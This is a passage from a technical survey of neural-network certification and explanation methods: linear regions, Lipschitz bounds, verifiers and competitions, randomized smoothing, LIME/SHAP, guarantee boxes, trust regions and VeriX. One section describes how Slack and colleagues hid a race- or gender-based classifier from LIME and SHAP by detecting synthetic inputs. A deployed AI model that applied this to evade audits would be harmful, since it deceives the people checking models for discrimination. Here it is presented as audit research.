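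For a fixed number of layers, the number of linear pieces along a straight line through the input space grows at most polynomially with the number of units. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that computing these pieces often takes seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units. On three networks that classify small color photographs, the line from an all-black image to a test image crossed on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces.

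Sotoudeh and Thakur's test of ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, shows the value of a complete list most clearly. They varied the distance of an approaching aircraft along one line, and ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" within a range where the advice was otherwise "weak left". A plot of sampled points along the same line missed this stretch, and they point out that nobody knows in advance how densely to sample.

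The result is exact only on the line. If a new photograph differs from a training photograph in thousands of pixel values, one straight path between them omits nearly all the ways of changing one into the other. Many points on that path are also blends of the two photographs, which a camera would not normally produce.

### Whether unvisited regions are dangerous

Most of the exact formulas a network applies to new inputs are unexamined, but that doesn't mean its behavior on them is likely to be bad. Lee and colleagues' ordinary network classified 98% of the test images correctly. No two of those images shared a region, so probably very few of them shared one with a training image. The network was therefore right in thousands of regions that it had probably never been trained in.

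One reason is that neighboring regions can have nearly the same formula. Crossing a wall switches a single unit on or off. Switching unit j on adds cⱼvⱼ to the score's gradient, where vⱼ is the gradient of the unit's pre-activation and cⱼ is the rate at which the score changes with the unit's output. In the two-input network, switching on h2 changes the gradient from (2, 2) to (−1, 5), because the output weight of h2 is −3. If that weight were −0.003, the gradient would change only to (1.997, 2.003), but the walls and the number of regions would be the same.

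The regions are also closer together than their number suggests. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbors as the network has inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. With 10 inputs, that average is at most 20, few enough to compute and compare all the neighboring formulas. In their networks with about 5 million regions, they estimated that any region can be reached from any other by crossing at most about 71 walls.

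Sotoudeh and Thakur's results give some idea of how much the formulas vary in practice. They computed integrated gradients, an explanation method that averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here a black image, to the input. An average of 92 evenly spaced samples came within 5% of the exact result on the path with about 2,600 pieces, and 223 were enough on the path with 14,100. So sampling less than 4% of the pieces was usually enough to estimate the average, although these figures leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples. An average can be accurate even when a few short pieces behave very differently, as the missed stretch of "strong left" did.

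The formulas can also change a lot over a short distance. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared images with adversarial versions, which an attacker alters slightly to change the predicted class. Along the path from an image to its adversarial version, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. On the color photographs, these paths also crossed about 1.8 times as many pieces as equally long paths in random directions. Neighboring formulas may therefore be similar in most directions but very different in the few an attacker would choose.

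Many regions also contain no input that anyone would supply. The binomial formula counts regions in the whole space, including those where a pixel has negative brightness or a house has a negative number of rooms. Even within the permitted range, most combinations of pixel values look like static. It does no harm if the data miss these regions, unless someone can feed the network arbitrary inputs.

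On the other hand, the regions that contain data are not a representative sample of the rest. Gaines and Bi found that these regions tend to have more neighbors than average in all three real datasets they tried. A person who checks the formulas at 10,000 training points and finds them all sensible therefore cannot infer that a similar share of the formulas in other regions is sensible.

Having few regions does not guarantee accuracy either. A purely linear model has one region, so a single input covers it, but the model may still be wrong almost everywhere. The number of regions also does not reliably indicate how well a network resists attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that ordinary networks typically had 2.5 to 3.4 times as many linear pieces along the same lines through input space as networks trained with DiffAI, a method designed to make robustness provable. But when they trained a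 digit-recognition network on adversarial examples instead, it was more robust than the ordinary one and had slightly more pieces.

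## Local Lipschitz bounds and certified neighborhoods

The exact formula at an input is guaranteed only up to the nearest wall, but a limit on the slope applies on both sides of it. Let g be the winning class's score minus another class's score, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. Then for an input x and any other input z,

g(z) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖z − x‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever the distance from z to x is less than g(x)/L. The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is therefore a certified radius against that class, and the smallest such ratio over all other classes is a certified radius for the prediction. If L is valid only inside a ball around x, the certified radius cannot exceed the radius of that ball.

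### Which slope to use

The two-input network from the earlier sections computes

f = 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3 ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1.

At (1, 1.5) the score is 4 and the gradient has length √8, or about 2.83. Dividing 4 by 2.83 gives the invalid radius of 1.41 from the earlier calculation. The score reaches zero only 1.08 away, at about (1.21, 0.44), because the path there enters a region with the steeper gradient (−1, 5). That gradient has length √26, or about 5.10, the largest of any region in this network. Dividing 4 by 5.10 therefore gives a sound radius of 0.78, more than twice the 0.354 that the simplex certificate gave by stopping at the first wall.

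A local limit gives a larger certified radius. No wall lies within 0.354 of (1, 1.5), so the score can fall by at most 0.354 × 2.83 = 1 over that distance. For the score to fall by the remaining 3, the input must move at least 3/5.10 = 0.59 further, so the certified radius is 0.354 + 0.59 = 0.94.

The slope to use also depends on the norm. If distance means the largest change to either input (the ℓ∞ norm), the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Its maximum is 6, which gives a certified radius of 0.67. The true distance under this norm is 0.92.

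Checking every region is possible in this example, but not in a large network. The simplest alternative is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives these constants for the ℓ2 norm. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, and a ReLU's is 1. For the two-input network the product is √2 × √13 = √26, which happens to be exact. For the one-input network f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1) it is √2 × √5 = 3.16, although no piece is steeper than 1. This is a valid upper bound but too high, because the network would reach it only if every layer stretched the same change as much as it can.

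### Computing the local constant

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that the local Lipschitz constant over a neighborhood equals the largest gradient norm there. For a function with several outputs, the Jacobian (the matrix with one gradient per output) replaces the gradient. A ReLU network has no gradient on a wall between linear regions, so they use a generalized Jacobian, which contains the gradients from all sides and their weighted averages at those points.

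Standard software such as PyTorch can return a value outside this set. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this cannot happen in networks whose walls are in general position, a condition that almost all networks satisfy.

Finding the largest norm is hard. If the exponential time hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms can guarantee even an approximation within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponential time to solve.

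Their exact method, LipMIP, therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. It represents each unit's state with a variable that must be 0 or 1, writes the network's output and gradient as linear constraints on these variables, and uses a mixed-integer optimization solver to find the largest gradient norm. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. Allowing the variables to take any value between 0 and 1 gives a faster but looser version, LipLP.

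The exact answers let Jordan and Dimakis measure the errors of other methods. CLEVER samples gradients in the neighborhood and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the maximum. FastLip determines which units could switch on or off in the neighborhood and uses this to bound the gradient. LipSDP describes the possible behavior of the ReLUs with quadratic constraints and solves a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices. The digit networks had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. The neighborhoods were ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1.

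| Method | Type of answer | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data | Seconds, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42% | −33% | 0.33 |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% | 20.6 |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 0% | 69.2 |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.23 |
| FastLip | Upper bound | +63% | +388% | 0.002 |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% | 20.6 |
| Product of layers | Upper bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 |

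Among the inexact methods, CLEVER came closest to the true constant on both kinds of network, but it provides no guarantee. Among the upper bounds, LipLP was the tightest on the digits and LipSDP on the synthetic data. LipSDP was at a disadvantage in this test of local ℓ∞ bounds because it bounds the slope over the whole input space and only for the ℓ2 norm. In a separate experiment, the absolute errors of the estimates grew during training, so a method that is accurate on an untrained network may be much less accurate on the trained one.

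### Underestimates and overestimates

The certified radius is inversely proportional to L. FastLip's L was 63% too high on the digits, which makes the radius 61% of what the exact constant would give. The certificate is still valid, but it covers a smaller neighborhood. CLEVER's L was 37% too low, which makes the radius 59% too large, so the ball may contain inputs with another class.

An underestimate of the Lipschitz constant doesn't always lead to a false claim, but it leaves the claim unproved. In the two-input network, a constant of 4 instead of 5.10 would give a radius of 1, which is still below the true distance of 1.08. Using the slope of 2.83 as the constant gives a radius of 1.41, which is too large, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes the two cases. CLEVER was too low on the digits and too high on the synthetic data, so its users cannot assume that its errors are on the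 safe side.

Software can also introduce underestimates. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of a certifier for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. The check uncovered flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance. The power method, a common way to compute how much a layer can stretch its input, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above, such as Gram iteration.

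### Local bounds for larger networks

The networks in the table had at most 70 hidden units. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, compute guaranteed bounds for AlexNet and VGG-16, image classifiers with many millions of weights. They start from a ball around one image, bound how far each layer's output can move, and use that distance as the radius of the ball for the next layer. If a unit cannot switch on anywhere in its ball, they remove it from the calculation. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than the product of the layers' global Lipschitz constants. They note that LipSDP can run on larger networks only with a simplification that voids its guarantee.

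They also define the constant differently, counting only changes measured from the center. These changes are enough for a certificate around that center, and the resulting constant can be much smaller than one that covers every pair of points. In the ball of radius 1.08 around (1, 1.5), the largest ratio between any two points is 5.10, but the largest ratio from the center is 3.71. Dividing 4 by 3.71 gives 1.08, the exact distance.

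Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, use the same name for a third quantity, the largest change in the output anywhere in the ball, not divided by distance. Dividing a margin by this quantity gives a meaningless radius. The correct test compares the quantity with the margin divided by √2. They compute an upper bound on it by semidefinite programming and give a condition that, when it holds, proves the bound exact and yields the worst input in the ball. The semidefinite programs become intractable for networks with hundreds of units, so the researchers first build a smaller network that gives the same outputs throughout the ball.

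### Bound propagation and complete search

A verifier can also bound the score directly, without first bounding its slope. For every input that differs from (1, 1.5) by at most 0.7 in each coordinate, x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.1 and 2.9, so the first hidden unit is on. The second unit's pre-activation, x1 − x2, lies between −1.9 and 0.9, so that unit may be on or off.

The crudest method keeps only these intervals. It combines the first unit's lowest output, 0.1, with the second unit's highest, 0.9, to get a lower bound on the score of 0.2 − 2.7 + 1 = −1.5. No input produces that combination, because the second unit is off where the first is at its lowest. The bound is valid but too low to prove anything.

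The triangle relaxation keeps some of the connection between the units. If a unit's pre-activation u lies between l < 0 and k > 0, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, and h ≤ k(u − l)/(k − l).

These three lines enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle. Here the third line gives the bound h ≤ 0.9(x1 − x2 + 1.9)/2.8. Replacing the second unit with this bound makes the lower bound on the score a linear function of x1 and x2, with a minimum of −0.15.

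A complete search then splits the problem by whether the second unit is on or off. If it is off, the score is 2 x1 + 2 x2 − 1, which is at least 1.2 in the box. If it is on, the score is −x1 + 5 x2 − 1, which is at least 1.3. Both lower bounds are positive, so the prediction is the same throughout the box.

| Method | Lower bound for changes up to 0.6 | Lower bound for changes up to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
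| Intervals | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Splitting on the second unit | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Splitting proves the property at 0.7, while the slope limit could certify it only up to 0.67 under the same norm. But the number of cases can double with each undecided unit, and a large network may have thousands of them. Practical verifiers therefore split only when the faster bound fails. For each case, they carry one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound per unit through the layers, which graphics processors can do quickly, instead of solving a full optimization problem.

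### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a new classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original network on all of them and returns the class with the most votes. If the top class has probability pA under this noise and the runner-up pB, the new classifier's prediction stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

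(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This is again a margin divided by a slope limit. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original network looks like.

A program has to estimate pA from a finite number of votes, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If 100,000 copies do, the radius rises only to 1.91.

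Smoothing works with any architecture because it treats the original network as a black box. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still change its answer very close to the input. The operator therefore has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the original network many times for each prediction.

### Networks with a built-in slope limit

Another approach is to design the network so that L is 1. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network cannot either. Designers usually achieve this with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances exactly. With such matrices, multiplying the layers' constants gives a much tighter bound than in ordinary networks. Certifying an input then takes a single run of the network to compute the margin. Under the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2,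 which accounts for two scores changing at once.

A low Lipschitz bound is useful only if the margins are large, so the training loss has to reward margins. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one small photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

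*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters, while earlier networks of this kind mostly had at most 32 million. The network mixes information between neighboring parts of an image by shifting some features sideways, which preserves distances, and it replaces the ReLU with an absolute value applied to some of the features. During training, an approximate update keeps the weight matrices nearly orthogonal, and an exact correction follows once per pass through the data. The network trains in a low-precision number format, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its slope limit holds therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

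### Current verifiers and certified accuracy

The main comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organizers run all tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight participating teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools.

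The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property for 1,982 and finding a counterexample for 1,182. Vibecheck, whose developers say they had AI write the code, came second with 3,108.

Some tools also returned wrong answers. The organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They listed none for Vibecheck or for PyRAT, which came third. A "proved" result from any of these programs is only as reliable as the program's code. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that others can check.

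Certified accuracy depends heavily on the norm and radius. The table gives recent results for CIFAR-10, which has 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Norm and radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
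| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The ℓ∞ results come from networks trained for one radius and then checked with α,β-CROWN. The ℓ2 results come from LipNeXt, and the two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks. Training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy from 57% to 41%. For CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues added computer-generated images to the training data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

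A low certified accuracy can also reflect the limits of the verifier. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified only 60.3% of images on a wider version of the first network in the table, but it ran out of time on another 14.3%. On the narrower network, 6.6% remained undecided, so the wider network may be stable on more images than the narrower one.

### Smooth activations and attention

Many newer networks use smooth curves instead of the ReLU. These networks have no linear regions, so the gradient at an input is generally exact only at that input, and checking a finite list of formulas cannot find the steepest slope. Dividing the margin by the steepest slope still works, because the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a ball is still its largest gradient norm there. Bound propagation works too, with straight lines above and below the curve instead of a triangle.

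The Lipschitz constants of activation functions are easy to compute. Luo and colleagues give 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU. Using 1 for GELU would make the product bound over 12 layers too low by a factor of 4.3. Luo and colleagues also found that earlier papers had used 1 for the sigmoid and for softmax, whose constant is 1/2. These overestimates made the certified neighborhoods smaller but did not invalidate the certificates.

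Attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate parts of a text or image to each other, is harder to bound. It computes weights from products of the input with itself, then applies those weights to the input. The slope of standard attention can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does when x grows, so no single constant covers all inputs. A constant does exist for inputs within a bounded set. Luo and colleagues review several formulas for it, one of which grows roughly with the square of the set's radius and the square root of the number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides its input).

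Some researchers have changed the mechanism instead, for example by computing the weights from squared distances. This gives a global Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with the length of the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers. For text, they describe a method that certifies other architectures against a number of edits to the input.

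### Center, radius and norm

All of these methods need a center, a radius and a norm, and the norm determines which changes count as small. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by one gray level changes each of its 3,072 numbers by 1/255, so the new image is inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. But its ℓ2 distance from the original is 55/255, which puts it outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, the same change has an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, outside even the ℓ2 ball of radius 1. Moving the camera slightly can change pixels along a sharp edge by far more than 8 gray levels, which puts the new image outside the ℓ∞ balls too.

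A verifier can work with more meaningful distances if someone supplies a model of how the input changes. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers only tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimeters. Another covers slanted handwritten digits. A second network generates the slanted images, and the verifier checks a ball around that network's settings.

For some small control networks, the certified set can include every permitted input. VNN-COMP has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, in which the verifier must prove a safety property over the entire bounded state space. The resulting certificate covers every input as long as the system stays within those bounds. Verifiers cannot cover every possible input when the input is a camera image with thousands of pixels.

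Where the balls cover only part of the input space, none of these methods establishes whether a deployment input will fall inside one. Once an input arrives, an operator can measure its distance to the certified test images, but the certificates don't show how often that distance will be small enough. With a 1-Lipschitz network, the operator can instead center a ball on the new input and get its radius from the same run that produces the prediction. This certificate covers inputs within that radius, but it does not connect the prediction to any image whose label a person has checked.

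## Explanations that state where they hold

Most local explanations, unlike the exact formula of a ReLU network, come without a stated range. LIME and SHAP, probably the two most popular explanation methods, need only the model's outputs. They return a weight for each feature but don't indicate how far from the input those weights apply.

### What LIME and SHAP fit

SHAP works in the same general way as LIME. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe both as fitting a surrogate, a simple linear model g that stands in for the original model f near an input x. Over a set of synthetic inputs z, the chosen g minimizes

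Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

The weight π(z) sets how much each synthetic input counts, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated surrogates. LIME bases π on the distance from x and uses the number of non-zero coefficients as Ω. SHAP derives both from game theory, so that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its average output over a background set of inputs.

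LIME and SHAP also generate their synthetic inputs differently. For tabular data, LIME adds random noise to the features. SHAP replaces the values of randomly chosen features with values from the background set.

The fit compares the model f and the surrogate g only at the synthetic inputs. For the one-input network f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1), a surrogate fitted close to x = 0.9 is g(z) = z. It matches the network exactly at z = 0.5, but at z = 2 it gives 2, while the network gives 0.

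### Hiding a biased model from the explainer

Synthetic inputs often look quite unlike real ones. Adding independent noise to every field of a person's record, for example, produces combinations that no real person has. Slack and colleagues used this difference to build models that discriminate in practice but look harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations.

They started with classifiers that decide purely on race or gender. They then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to distinguish real records from synthetic ones, and combined the two into a new model:

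- if the record looks real, return the biased classifier's answer;
- otherwise, return the answer of a harmless classifier that uses an unrelated feature.

The test used criminal-justice records of 6,172 Florida defendants (the COMPAS dataset), crime figures for 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German loan applications. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, and how often the disguised model gave the same answer as the biased one on held-out records.

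| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same answers, LIME version | Same answers, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and its coefficient for the unrelated feature from 0 to 0.42. Changing the width of LIME's neighborhood did not prevent this. SHAP resisted the attack better: when the harmless classifier combined two unrelated features, the attack displaced race in only 67% of COMPAS records. The versions built to fool SHAP also changed up to a quarter of the biased classifier's answers.

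This is deliberate deception, and an ordinary developer has no reason to build such a model. But LIME described the disguised model fairly accurately on the inputs it sampled, which were not the inputs on which the model would make decisions. A model built without intent to deceive can have a milder form of the same problem, because training does little to control what a model does on records that never occur.

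### Boxes tested by sampling

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, keep the surrogate and compute a range for it as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They call the surrogate faithful at an input z if |f(z) − g(z)| is below a tolerance the user chooses.

For the one-input network, the surrogate g(z) = z is exact between 0 and 1. Above 1 the error is 2z − 2, which reaches a tolerance of 0.1 at z = 1.05. Below 0 the network returns 0, so the error reaches 0.1 at z = −0.1. The explanation would then be "the slope is 1 for inputs between −0.1 and 1.05".

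With many features, nobody can check every point, so the method only requires the box to have high purity, which is the share of its volume where the surrogate is faithful. The method guarantees with 99% confidence that the purity is at least 99%. In the example, the box could therefore extend about 0.012 further, into inputs where the error exceeds the tolerance.

To establish the guarantee, the program draws points uniformly from the box and accepts the box only if the surrogate is faithful at all of them. If the purity were below 99%, the chance of 459 points all passing would be less than 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. The algorithm tests many boxes during a search, so it makes each test stricter to keep the total chance of a wrong acceptance at 1%.

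Finding a large box is harder than testing one. Havasi and colleagues prove that approximating the largest box for D features can require a number of queries that grows like C(D, ⌊D/2⌋), the number of ways to choose half the features. That number is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their proof constructs one possible model for each choice, each with an extra region where the surrogate is faithful. These regions do not overlap, so each query can rule out at most one model.

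Their algorithm therefore looks for a good box instead of the best one:

1. Find an interval for each feature alone, with all the others fixed at their original values.
2. Merge the features into larger and larger groups, adding them one at a time and searching only within the limits already found.
3. At each step, sample points and look for a box that contains many faithful points and no unfaithful ones.
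4. Test the box on fresh points. If any of them fails, add the failures to the list of points to avoid and search again.

The tests used five small datasets and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units. With a linear surrogate, the search took about 17,000 queries per explanation for 4 features and 269,000 for 30. A greedy method that grows a box outward from the input took 188,000 and 1.6 million, respectively, and found much smaller boxes. On the 30-feature data, its typical box had sides about a third as long, which makes its volume about 15 orders of magnitude smaller.

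The main experiment tested whether the boxes expose false explanations. Havasi and colleagues wrote a linear explanation that gave zero weight to an important feature. They computed boxes for this explanation with two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five datasets, the box was much shorter along that feature for the model that used it. They had excluded inputs far from the decision boundary and inputs where the false explanation held over a wide range, so the experiment covers cases where a difference should appear.

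A pure box can still contain real inputs for which the explanation is wrong, because purity is measured by volume and real data may occupy only a tiny part of the box. The disguised models of Slack and colleagues could therefore pass the test. If nearly every uniformly drawn point looks synthetic, the harmless classifier answers nearly every query, and the program certifies a description of that classifier. The comparison of box sizes also used a loose definition of "faithful", which required only that the surrogate predict the same class as the model, even if the two disagreed about how the score changes.

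### Trust regions

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest cube centered on the input, with half-width w, in which the explanation's fidelity is everywhere at least a threshold θ. They define fidelity as 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's output and the explanation's.

With θ = 0.9, the one-input example at x = 0.9 has a trust region from 0.75 to 1.05. The explanation also holds well below 0.75, but the trust region is a cube centered on the input, so the nearest failure in any direction limits it on every side.

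The algorithm's outer loop proposes a half-width for the cube. If the cube passes, the loop tries a larger one. If the cube fails, the loop goes halfway back to the size of the last cube that passed. The inner loop uses at most Q queries to look for a violation and samples only the part of the cube that earlier rounds have not covered. One strategy samples uniformly. Another picks random centers and samples around them, and an adaptive version repeatedly drops the half of the centers with the highest fidelities and samples more around the rest. The experiments used 10 rounds and values of Q from 10 to 10,000, so an explanation took at most 100,000 queries.

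The guarantee depends on how much room the violations take up. Suppose that somewhere in the cube the fidelity falls short of θ by at least a margin η. For uniform sampling, the probability of wrongly accepting the cube is at most

exp(−Q · F),

where F is the share of the sampled volume in which fidelity is within η of its lowest value. If F is one in 1,000 and Q is 10,000, the probability is at most 0.00005. If F is one in a million, the bound is 0.99, which is practically no guarantee.

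F is not known in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they have sampled. A small region that no sample has hit does not affect that estimate. The box test of Havasi and colleagues does not need the estimate because its guarantee is weaker. It allows 1% of the volume to be bad, wherever that 1% is.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their method on a piecewise linear function with a known answer. With 1,000 input variables, the true half-width of the cube was 0.001, and all three strategies returned 0.0009 to 0.001 using 10,000 queries per round. They took between 0.6 and 14 seconds, compared with 289 seconds for an existing optimization tool. With 10 input variables, the true half-width was 0.1, but the non-adaptive strategy with random centers returned 0.117 on average. A cube of that size has almost five times the volume of the correct one and includes points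 that violate the threshold.

On credit records with 23 features, reusing LIME explanations within their trust regions saved more than 80% of the queries needed to compute a new explanation for every person. However, a person counted as covered if their values for the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell within the region, so some of these people were outside the certified cube. Fidelity for them was usually above the threshold of 0.75 anyway, but this was observed on one dataset and isn't guaranteed. Even that threshold allows an explanation to be wrong by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

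LIME's trust regions were typically much larger than SHAP's, though LIME was often less accurate at the input itself, where SHAP usually matched the model exactly. For one person, LIME's fidelity was below the threshold even at the input, so it had no trust region.

If the model has a known Lipschitz constant L, part of the region needs no sampling. When a linear explanation with coefficients α matches the model at x, its error stays within a tolerance t for every input within

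t / (‖α‖ + L)

of x. In the one-input example this is 0.1/(1 + 1) = 0.05, a third of the true half-width of 0.15. This part of the range is proved and not merely tested.

### Verified explanations

Another line of work uses verifiers to prove that an explanation holds for every point in its range. Here the explanation is a set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same, rather than a description of how the score changes. If those features stay exactly as they are, the others can all vary by up to ε at once without changing the predicted class. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, call such a set a robust explanation. It is optimal if letting any one of its features vary along with the free features could change the prediction.

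The VeriX program takes the features one at a time. It uses a verifier to check whether the prediction is certain to stay the same when the current feature and all those already found irrelevant vary together. If so, VeriX marks the feature as irrelevant. If not, the feature stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows how changing it could alter the prediction.

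The two-input network above has a score of 0.5 at (1, 0.5), and its local formula is −x1 + 5 x2 − 1. With ε = 0.2 and x2 fixed, varying x1 from 0.8 to 1.2 never brings the score below 0.3, so x1 is irrelevant. Lowering x2 to 0.3 makes the score −0.5, so x2 is the explanation. With ε = 0.05, no allowed change can make the score negative, and the explanation is empty. With ε = 0.6, either feature alone can change the class, so the explanation contains both. Which features count as important therefore depends on ε, which the user has to choose.

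The order in which VeriX checks features also affects the size of the explanation, because VeriX finds a set from which nothing can be removed, which is not necessarily the smallest set. On MNIST digits with ε = 5%, checking the least sensitive pixels first gave explanations averaging 181 of 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. The average time was 175 seconds per image. On GTSRB traffic signs with ε = 0.5%, explanations had 357 pixels and took 854 seconds.

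LIME took 9 seconds on MNIST and Anchors, a program that searches for decisive parts of an image, took 13, but their explanations had more than 430 pixels. Wu and colleagues pasted the parts that Anchors selected from each image onto 1,000 other images. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs. VeriX would be certain to pass such a test if the changes stayed within ε, but its proofs do not cover replacing an entire background, which is a much larger change.

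A later version, VeriX+, tests pixels in batches and uses bound propagation to choose a better order. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the two programs on the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out images with an empty explanation. It also reports that explanations tend to be larger for unfamiliar images. The table shows the paper's results for convolutional networks.

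| Images | ε | VeriX, pixels | VeriX, seconds | VeriX+, pixels | VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| GTSRB | 1% | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

For larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. If a program keeps a pixel fixed whenever the verifier times out, its explanation is still valid but larger than necessary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports that, on a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the standard method took almost 4 hours per MNIST image at ε = 0.25 and returned 452 pixels. It kept all of them because the verifier timed out without finding a counterexample.

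The paper addresses this by labeling such pixels "unknown" and letting them vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The explanations had about the same total size, 457 pixels, but 207 of those pixels now came with a counterexample, and the time fell to 74 minutes. For CIFAR-10, the time fell from about 7 hours to just under 2. These averages come from only three images per dataset. On a tiny network with 20 hidden units, the same program took 21 seconds per digit.

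Verified explanations avoid the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, because the proof covers every input in the range, whether or not it looks real. But the range includes only inputs that keep the exact values of the fixed features, so a new image is covered only if it matches the original in every pixel of the explanation.

This is easy to overlook. The first VeriX paper explains a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the center of the taxiway. Wu and colleagues suggest that the explanations, computed with ε = 5%, mean that modest changes such as different brightness will not compromise taxiing. But the proof covers only images in which the fixed pixels are unchanged, and a change in brightness normally alters those pixels too.

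### What attributions reveal about the model

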